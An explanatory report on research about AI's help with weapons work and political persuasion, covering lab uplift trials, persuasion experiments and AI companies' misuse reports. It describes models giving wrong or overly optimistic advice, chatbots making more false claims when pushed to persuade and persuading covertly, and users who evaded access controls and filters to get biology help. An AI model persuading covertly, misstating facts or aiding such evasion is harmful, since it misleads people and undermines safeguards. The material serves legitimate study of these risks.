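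The groups are too small for the difference to mean much. If AI had no effect and four of the ten would have succeeded anyway, at least three of those four would be in the AI group by chance about 26 percent of the time. The second attempt is harder to interpret, because the paper describes one more success in the internet group, which would make two, but gives the total as three. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the internet group may have done better than it would have without that help.

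The pilot is more informative about how AI can fail beginners. In early sessions, Romero-Severson and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text-based model they switched to did not have this problem, but some participants said its long answers slowed them down.

The non-profit Active Site ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from OpenAI,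 Anthropic and Google, which ran without the companies' usual safety filters.

All participants took a four-hour class on using AI, then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to choose their own methods and materials. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Before the trial, the researchers registered completion of three core tasks as their main measure.

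| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people finished all three core tasks, four in the AI group and five in the internet group. Two more completions in the AI group would have reversed the result, raising its rate to 7.8 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for the internet group. The AI group was 0.79 times as likely to finish, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or making success about two and a half times as likely.

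The trial was large enough to detect the effect the researchers expected, which was that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rates actually observed, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The result is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

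The individual tasks provide more data, because more people completed some of them. AI's clearest advantage was in growing cells. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance in the whole group, but met it among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, where 80 percent succeeded with AI and 63 percent without. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Comparing several tasks makes it more likely that one will show a difference by chance, so this result alone would be weak evidence. But the AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked within four of the tasks.

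Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 percent probability that the effect was positive. They decided on this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure, though it makes better use of the data.

Small gains on individual tasks could compound over a long project. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of three independent tasks, a person would be about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three. The main result shows no sign of such a rise, but it is based on too few completions to rule one out with confidence.

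### Why beginners did better on screen than at the bench

The computer trial found a fourfold gain in accuracy on questions (range 2.63 to 6.87), while the Active Site trial found perhaps a 1.4-fold gain in success at a laboratory task (range 0.74 to 2.62). The ranges do not overlap, although the trials measured different things. Stronger AI cannot explain the difference, because both trials used much the same generation of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.

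Exam questions leave out much of what a beginner has to do. Experts write them in technical language and include the relevant facts, whereas a beginner may not know which facts matter or what to ask next. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners also could not tell when an answer was wrong. Participants with AI became less convinced that it was useful as the weeks passed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching a skilled person work shows things that text does not.

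Some participants made little use of the models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify a problem. Yet people who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for the researchers to check this.

The results on individual tasks do not fit well with the obvious explanation for the failures, that the beginners lacked manual skill. Growing cells depends heavily on practised technique, yet more than half of the beginners managed it without AI. Part of assembling DNA is a puzzle that people solve on a computer before they touch any equipment. A language model should have been most useful there, but AI gave no advantage in assembling DNA.

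Rodriguez and colleagues, at SecureBio and RAND, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in November 2026 to find out what had gone wrong. Sixty of the 77 people in the AI group had requested materials for this task. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, and 12 of those 56 succeeded. This apparent success rate of 21 percent among people who had the right plan and only had to carry it out suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle.

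But many of the 56 had ordered several options at once, including the correct ones. The notebooks showed what each person used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used a wrong combination of materials, including the four the original analysis had already counted as wrong. Another four had the right materials but the wrong method. This left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded.

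| | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a plan that could work | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Failed with a plan that could work | 44 | 17 |
| Success rate with such a plan | 21% | 41% |

In the original count, 44 of the 48 failures seemed to happen during lab work. In the recount, at most 17 did, and the other 31 people had a plan that would have failed no matter who carried it out. The transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice on these planning choices.

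The 41 percent is an upper estimate, because the 31 people with faulty plans might have made practical mistakes even with sound ones, and the 29 who chose correctly may have been more capable in general. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task. That is 32 percent instead of 16, compared with 18 percent in the internet group. Better advice alone could therefore have given the AI group a large advantage on this task instead of none, although people would still have had to produce the virus to complete all three tasks.

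Bad advice thus explains part of the null result, which makes the result weaker evidence that tacit knowledge protects against misuse. The need for practical skill can remain an obstacle for years, but developers can correct a model's mistakes in its next version. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. Their prediction is reasonable, but it is based on the models' answers and not yet on what people achieve with them.

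### Experts with newer models

Trials with trained biologists are newer and smaller, and participants produce only a written plan. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience 16 hours to write a complete procedure for a difficult piece of virology that other scientists had already published. Graders checked each procedure for 18 possible critical failures, any of which would make the whole attempt fail.

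The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures in their procedures, a clear improvement on the average of 6.6 for ten who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than six who had only the internet. But Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat an average below 1.8 as notable. Nobody wrote a complete procedure, and even the best one contained two critical failures, so anyone who followed one of these procedures without correcting it would have failed.

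These averages are rough. In an earlier trial, biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than those who later used the newer Opus 4.6. The earlier group had four days instead of three to fit in their 16 hours, so the schedule or the choice of participants may have mattered as much as the model. When Mythos Preview worked as an agent without a biologist, it averaged 4.0, slightly better than the people who used it.

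Anthropic then tested Claude Mythos 5 on more ambitious work. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user, planned a catastrophic attack on paper. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but scrutiny revealed critical gaps in every plan. In chemistry, seven people with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic found significant uplift for the seven who used the model, though a comparison group of three is very small.

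In one defensive exercise, biologists designed protection for crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Each team had a biologist working with an AI expert. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on three teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. The teams finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

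Anthropic concluded that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But with six teams, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five if both kinds of team were equally good. No team worked without AI, so the time saved is only the graders' estimate. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, but graders could not reliably tell which submissions came from specialists. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it would have been impossible without the model. Together, the two exercises are fair evidence that AI can narrow the gap between a general biologist and a specialist in written work, at least in this field.

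Biology experts who tried to plan attacks with Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. No expert rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. It rarely offered new ideas, and it presented optimistic plans until someone challenged them. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward, so this weakness hinders beginners more than experts.

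Anthropic treats these models as having reached its first weapons threshold, which is helping people with basic technical training, though it says it cannot be fully confident that they have. It judges that they have not reached the second, where a model could replace a rare specialist, but it called this decision much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic writes more firmly in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* that Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". The published trials support a more cautious statement. They show faster and better planning, but none yet shows an amateur completing work that was previously out of reach.

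The outside review of Mythos 5.1 agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about the second threshold, but objects to how much depends on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of them in chemistry. It also criticises the company for not asking an independent body to check its findings on biological and chemical weapons, though it had done so for some other dangers.

Chemical weapons get less attention than biological ones throughout this research. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because a pandemic could be worse than a chemical attack, and it uses the results to judge both kinds of weapon. Aum Shinrikyo succeeded only with its chemical weapons, so a company that tests mainly for biological risks could miss the more achievable attack. The chemists who worked with Mythos 5 rated its help somewhat higher than the biologists did.

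### What trials leave unmeasured

A trial can estimate how AI changes a person's chance of success, but not how many people will try. Nobody could ethically test whether access to AI leads someone to attempt an attack they would otherwise have considered hopeless. Trial volunteers are paid to do harmless work in a laboratory that someone else has equipped. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, find premises and avoid attention, and AI might or might not make these tasks easier. An attacker might also keep trying for longer than eight weeks.

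Laboratory trials also use harmless substitutes for weapons work. The Active Site participants handled materials that the organisers had judged low-risk, and did the tasks separately rather than as one project. Active Site describes the virus in its trial as simpler to make than influenza. Neither success at such tasks nor failure to complete them within eight weeks would prove whether a person could make a weapon.

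No published trial appears to have compared trained biologists working at the bench with and without AI. This is a serious gap, because experts can recognise a model's mistakes and already have the manual skills that beginners lack. METR points out that such a trial would be hard to run because experts are harder to recruit than novices, success in original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and dangerous subjects require more oversight. Its essay, written by one of the Active Site trial's senior researchers, calls for pilot studies to start now.

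Developers also release new models faster than anyone can run a trial. They launched four new leading models while participants in the Active Site trial were still at work, and the results appeared about six months after the last session. Staff who can organise such trials are scarcer than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than one widely used set of biology test questions. METR's essay proposes running a large trial about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do. It also urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good safeguards take months to develop.

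## Experiments on AI persuasion and propaganda

In controlled experiments, AI now changes opinions more in text conversations than champion debaters do. The effect is much smaller when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and politics comes up only by chance.

### How the experiments work

In the standard design, participants rate how strongly they agree with a statement, often from 0 to 100, before and after they read a persuasive message or talk to a persuasive chatbot. A randomly chosen control group reads nothing on the subject or chats about something unrelated. Researchers measure the effect as the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

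In an early experiment on propaganda, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021 (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024). They took six articles from real covert campaigns, probably aligned with Iran or Russia, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 write new articles on the same subjects. One original article claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Participants did not rate the claims before reading. Among people who had read nothing on a subject, 24.4 percent agreed with the article's main claim, compared with 43.5 percent of those who had read GPT-3's version.

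Reading the article raised agreement with the claim from 24.4 to 43.5 percent. This is an increase of 19.1 percentage points, or about 19 more people in every 100. Relative to the 24.4 percent who agreed without reading the article, the increase was 78 percent.

Other experiments measure the average change in ratings on the 0 to 100 scale, which is also reported in percentage points. An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved by ten, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move. It does not mean that ten percent of people changed sides, since someone who moves from 20 to 30 still disagrees.

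### AI against human persuaders

The original propaganda did slightly better than GPT-3's, with 47.4 percent of its readers agreeing. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles failed to make the intended point. Without those two, agreement rose to 45.6 percent, and the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. A propagandist could have achieved the same improvement by reading the articles before publication and discarding the failures. Goldstein and colleagues also calculated that the best GPT-3 articles, written from improved instructions, would have reached 52.7 percent. That figure is probably too high, because they used the survey results to identify the best articles, and some of those will have scored well by chance.

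*Generative propaganda* later examined real AI propaganda by comparing articles on the war in Ukraine that DC Weekly, a Russian-backed website, published before and after it started using AI tools. The site produced many more articles with AI, and readers found them no less credible or persuasive (reported by Dolan (2025) for the psychology news site PsyPost), so for written articles AI mainly saves labour.

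Newer models have out-persuaded expert humans in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed British policy by text with either a person or an AI model, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

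| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

No individual human persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. Among participants who began opposed to the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the kind of persuader.

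For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost immediately. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The AI's advantage therefore probably did not come from a rhetorical technique that people lack.

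The format may have favoured the AI, because the debaters could not paste in prepared text or speak. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, so the experiments do not show whether AI would do better than a friend or a trusted doctor. Even so, much political campaigning already happens by text message, where a campaign could replace paid staff with AI.

### Whether tailoring helps

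Tailoring a message to one person made it only slightly more persuasive in the largest test, although many warnings about AI propaganda assume a much larger effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Some models received a participant's own explanation of their views, and others were trained with details such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point, while a typical conversation moved opinion by about nine points.

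*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one on controversial American issues.

Some earlier evidence looked more favourable to tailoring. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated AI-generated messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their political ideology. But as *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out, people can admire a message without changing their minds. A voter may rate an advertisement highly because they already agree with it.

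These results count against the idea that a large file of personal data would give a campaign unusual power over each voter. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a chatbot answering someone's own arguments. Even a chatbot with no personal data can adapt to what a person types, so comparing it with a better-informed chatbot measures only the value of the extra data.

### Whether conversation beats a written message

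In the 2025 experiments, some participants read a 200-word message written by AI instead of having a conversation with it. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points more than its written message did, a 41 percent larger effect. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52 percent. Argyle and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear persuasive benefit from interaction.

The difference may have more to do with the amount of information people receive than with dialogue itself. The conversations in the 2025 experiments lasted nine minutes on average, while most adults can read 200 words in about a minute. A longer written message might have narrowed the gap. Experiments on conspiracy theories support this explanation, because a single written reply to a person's stated reasons also reduced belief.

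AI differs from broadcast media mainly in its ability to hold a conversation. A radio station can transmit a persuasive script to millions, but it cannot answer a listener's objection. Advertisers were already sending different messages to different groups before language models existed. Canvassers can answer objections, but only one household at a time. The professionals who competed against AI had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers, and a large chatbot service could hold that many at once.

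### The cost in accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, researchers gave models different instructions to find out what made some chatbots more persuasive. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when models were simply told to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less effective. Across strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

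Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims. The system rated 81 percent as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a chatbot would move opinion by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate. The average chatbot in the experiments made fewer than six claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate. The most persuasive chatbot would thus make between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average chatbot.

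The chatbots' persuasiveness did not appear to come from lying. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, models pushed to produce many facts run out of good ones and start making false claims. One training method made models more accurate without changing how persuasive they were.

People are not good at detecting the false claims. In the 2026 contest with debaters, people who heard a higher share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Whoever builds or runs the chatbot therefore has more control over its accuracy than the audience does.

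Commercial safeguards can't fully control this, because persuasion does not require the largest model. In the 2025 experiments, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model came with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasive effect. A cheaper technique raised a small open-weight model's effect from about six points to nine, as much as one version of GPT-4o achieved. The small model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would persuade best. AI could therefore make skilled persuasion cheaper and also extend it to groups without access to a leading company's model.

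### Using facts against conspiracy theories

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over several exchanges, while a control group talked to AI about something else. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent, as from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect lasted at least two months, although many researchers had thought such beliefs barely respond to evidence.

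*Science*, which published the paper, has since issued an expression of concern. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says the researchers had found inconsistencies in how they applied their rules for including participants. The researchers say a reanalysis supports their findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The corrected data, which they released in September 2026, cover 2,044 believers and still show a fall of about 20 percent.

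In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then looked for the cause by changing one feature of the conversation at a time, with 2,193 more people. The AI still reduced belief when participants knew it was meant to change their minds, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and when its replies were half as long. Only telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument substantially weakened the effect.

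This is encouraging because it suggests that people with firm beliefs will respond to relevant evidence. But it also fits the finding that false claims can persuade, since someone who knows too little to rebut a good argument may not be able to rebut a bad one either. Other experiments have used AI to persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, according to the 2026 paper on debaters. Whether the public benefits therefore depends on what the chatbot's operator tells it to argue.

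### Candidates, petitions and donations

Opinions about candidates are harder to change than opinions about obscure policies. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Hause Lin, David Rand and others had 2,306 people talk with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the average effect at two to three points on a 100-point scale of support. The effect was larger among people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate, and Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris.

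According to The Star's *Studies* (2025), similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland moved opposition supporters by up to ten points. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-wing ones, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. Talking about policy was more persuasive than talking about the candidates' personalities.

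Vargiu and Nai contrast the results of the chatbot experiments with political advertising, which typically shifts votes by less than one percentage point. Treating the two figures as equivalent overstates AI's advantage, because the experiments measured stated support immediately after a conversation, and a voter can become three points warmer towards a candidate and still vote for the opponent.

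Two later sets of experiments measured what people did as well as what they said. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied 14,779 British adults, who could sign real petitions with their names and email addresses after talking to a chatbot. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. In the contest with professional canvassers, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control group, AI raised giving by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

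The kinds of conversation that changed opinions most did not produce the most petition signatures. Giving factual information was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the least effective of eight at getting people to sign, though it still increased signing. AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support a petition, but it increased signing mainly among people who did. One study compared only 15 kinds of conversation and the other only eight, too few to rule out a link between opinion and action. But the results suggest that a campaign could use AI to mobilise its supporters without converting any opponents.

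Signing a petition and giving away part of a small bonus take little effort, so the results are weaker evidence about whether AI can persuade people to join a protest or change their vote. Those decisions can involve more risk or be more closely tied to a person's identity.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, only 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect on people's views remained after one month. For the candidate conversations, about a third of the effect remained after a month. The effects of the debunking conversations faded less, perhaps because people keep hearing new arguments about taxes and elections but rarely return to the evidence for a particular conspiracy theory.

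The longest follow-up was to the contest between AI and human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of them had discussed policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on charitable giving after about four and a half months.

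An effect of 1.9 points after so long is still notable for a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. But a campaign that wanted most of the initial effect on election day would have to reach voters shortly before it, or repeatedly. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people stop listening.

### What happens outside a paid survey

Researchers pay their participants, whereas a campaign has to win people's attention. In the 2025 experiments, participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet they continued for an average of seven. This suggests some people find these conversations interesting once they start. But the participants had all volunteered for a survey, and many voters would never start such a conversation.

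A chatbot's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. Suppose a chatbot shifts the opinions of voters who talk to it by ten points, but only 2 percent of voters agree to do so. The average shift across all voters is 0.2 points (0.02 × 10). Making the chatbot 50 percent more persuasive would raise this to 0.3 points, while getting 10 percent of voters to talk to it would raise it to 1.0.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this for eight weeks, raising the subject only when it fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants used an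 ordinary chatbot for the same period, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Hidden persuasion changed support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by an estimated one percentage point, and the open conversation changed it by 21. The one-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect on support could be zero.

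Part of the difference arose because the service had few opportunities to raise the argument. Although the researchers had chosen a subject related to work and money, only a third of the participants had seen it mentioned after five weeks. The team then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but 40 percent still never encountered the argument. Those who did changed their views only about a fifth as much as people who had the open conversation, since a passing remark in a discussion of household bills is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

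Participants who used the persuasive chatbot were also slightly more likely to think that it was biased and less willing to recommend it. A company could make its chatbot persuade more forcefully, but it would be easier to catch. In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about subjects such as baseball, which attracted widespread attention.

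The experiment is the best evidence so far that laboratory results overstate how well a chatbot can covertly persuade people in everyday use. Other chatbots could have a larger effect, because the researchers told this one to be restrained and did not train it specifically to persuade. The experiment also tested only one issue, although the researchers expect an even smaller effect on a more polarised issue.

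Elections also differ from surveys in that voters hear rival messages, and none of these experiments had two chatbots argue opposite sides to the same person. If both sides used equally good AI, much of the effect might cancel out. If only one side had it, its advantage over a rival with elite debaters would be about 4.6 points immediately after a conversation, going by the 2026 contest. But the two sides' messages might reach different people, so subtracting one effect from the other gives only a rough estimate.

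### When people ask about politics themselves

The argument that audiences ignore propaganda is weaker when people start the conversation. A chatbot already has the attention of someone who asks it which party has the better housing policy, and its operator does not have to pay to reach them.

In a separate test within their experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Slanted answers can therefore noticeably shift opinion when people actually discuss the subject, even if the chatbot does not say it is trying to persuade them.

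Political conversations are still a small share of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last full week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues together accounted for about 5.75 percent.

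A small share can still be a lot of people. If Americans had a hypothetical 100 million chatbot conversations in a week, the same percentages would mean 510,000 about elections and 10,000 asking for advice on how to vote. But people who ask about politics are probably more politically engaged than average, and their opinions tend to be harder to change. Many may want a particular fact, such as where to vote, and leave once they have it.

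Outsiders could look for hidden persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same political questions and checking whether its answers shift. This would work well for a chatbot that favours one party with everyone, but it would be harder with one like the chatbot in the basic income experiment, which argued for the policy with opponents and against it with supporters. An auditor using a single account would see only one side, and would need accounts with different political histories to detect this.

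## Recorded use of AI for weapons research and propaganda

Records of real attempts to misuse AI are much fuller for propaganda than for weapons. AI companies have caught governments, political groups and advertising firms using chatbots to produce propaganda, most of which reached few people. They have also found scientists using chatbots for research that could help a weapons programme. In October 2026, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that his greatest fear about AI, its use for biological weapons, had not yet come true.

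### Who keeps the records

Most of the evidence comes from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. An AI company can sometimes catch propagandists while they are still planning a campaign, whereas a social media platform usually finds the campaign once posts are circulating. But Anthropic can no longer see a campaign after it goes live, and then depends on public posts, journalists and other companies to learn what happened.

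Each company also sees only its own users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that people who misuse AI typically combine it with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages of the work. One company might see requests for slogans, while another sees requests for the software that posts them. Neither can see requests to an open-weight model running on someone's own computer.

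The companies then choose what to publish. Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases and does not consider them typical. Its first threat report described one commercial influence network, and its September 2026 report describes nine influence operations. The increase could come from more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish. Commercial interests may also affect what the companies publish. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of banned ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China. Independent confirmation would be especially useful here because OpenAI has a stake in how Americans regard AI. Outsiders sometimes supply the first lead. OpenAI tipped Anthropic off about a network in Kenya, and All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, did the same for one in the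 Central African Republic.

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and question suspects, but they keep most of what they learn secret. Election monitors work publicly, so other people can check their counts, but they miss private messages and conversations with chatbots.

A propaganda operation's volume is the amount of material it produces, its reach is the number of people who see that material, and its effect is the change in what those people believe or do. AI companies can measure volume fairly well because their own models wrote the text, but they can only estimate reach and almost never measure effect.

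### Five cases in biology

Anthropic's report includes five cases of possible biological misuse. The company believes no other private company has published such evidence about its own platform. The people involved were working scientists doing dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of them intended harm.

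In May 2026, Anthropic's automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, covert access to American AI models from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. It banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that had hidden the users' location, and informed governments and other AI companies. The platform's operator returned within days and later sent biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

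Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. These viruses kill roughly half of people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently from person to person. The researcher used Claude to plan studies, analyse data and edit text. The research group probably had samples of the virus. Anthropic's filters block high-risk biology on its stronger models, so the researcher did all of this work on its weakest ones. The company judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical and that the project was at a very early stage.

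In a third case, a reseller passed on access to more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans, in about an hour. The applicant's state-linked laboratory planned to work with live viruses from the family that includes smallpox. The filter did not block the request because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one.

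The other two cases concerned toxins, which do not spread between people. One researcher compiled a catalogue of venom molecules and built software to improve them. The stated goal was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue also covered molecules that paralyse. The other researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme, and told Claude to be vague about the identities of some substances in progress reports. Anthropic's filter let most of this work through because the company had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential, not to stop scientists from working on new molecules.

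### Why Anthropic could not settle intent

Each part of the scientists' suspicious behaviour could have an innocent explanation. Any scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to evade the company's controls to use Claude, even for cancer research. Scientists might keep a progress report vague to hide a weapon or to protect unpublished results from a foreign company. Military institutes also study diseases to protect soldiers.

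Even honest answers from the scientists might not have established what the research was for. Anthropic cites the Soviet weapons organisation Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A scientist can therefore describe a project truthfully without knowing why the government is funding it. Anthropic banned both toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, a violation it could establish without deciding the purpose of the research.

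People working on conventional weapons made their purpose much clearer. Anthropic also describes a small team in Russia that used Claude to write and test software for a swarm of armed drones. A researcher in China used it to build planning software for attacks on air defences, then changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Software is part of these weapons, so a model that writes good code contributes to them directly, whereas in biology somebody still has to do the laboratory work.

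### What it means that they were scientists

All five biological cases involved people who already had scientific training, and some also had suitable laboratories. AI made their existing work faster or easier, but did not enable people without that training to do it. The time saved may also have been a small part of the whole project. If writing a grant application takes one month of a three-year project, cutting that to an hour shortens the project by less than 3 percent. Help with choosing or interpreting experiments could save much more time, and Anthropic says its cases ranged from document work to real research assistance.

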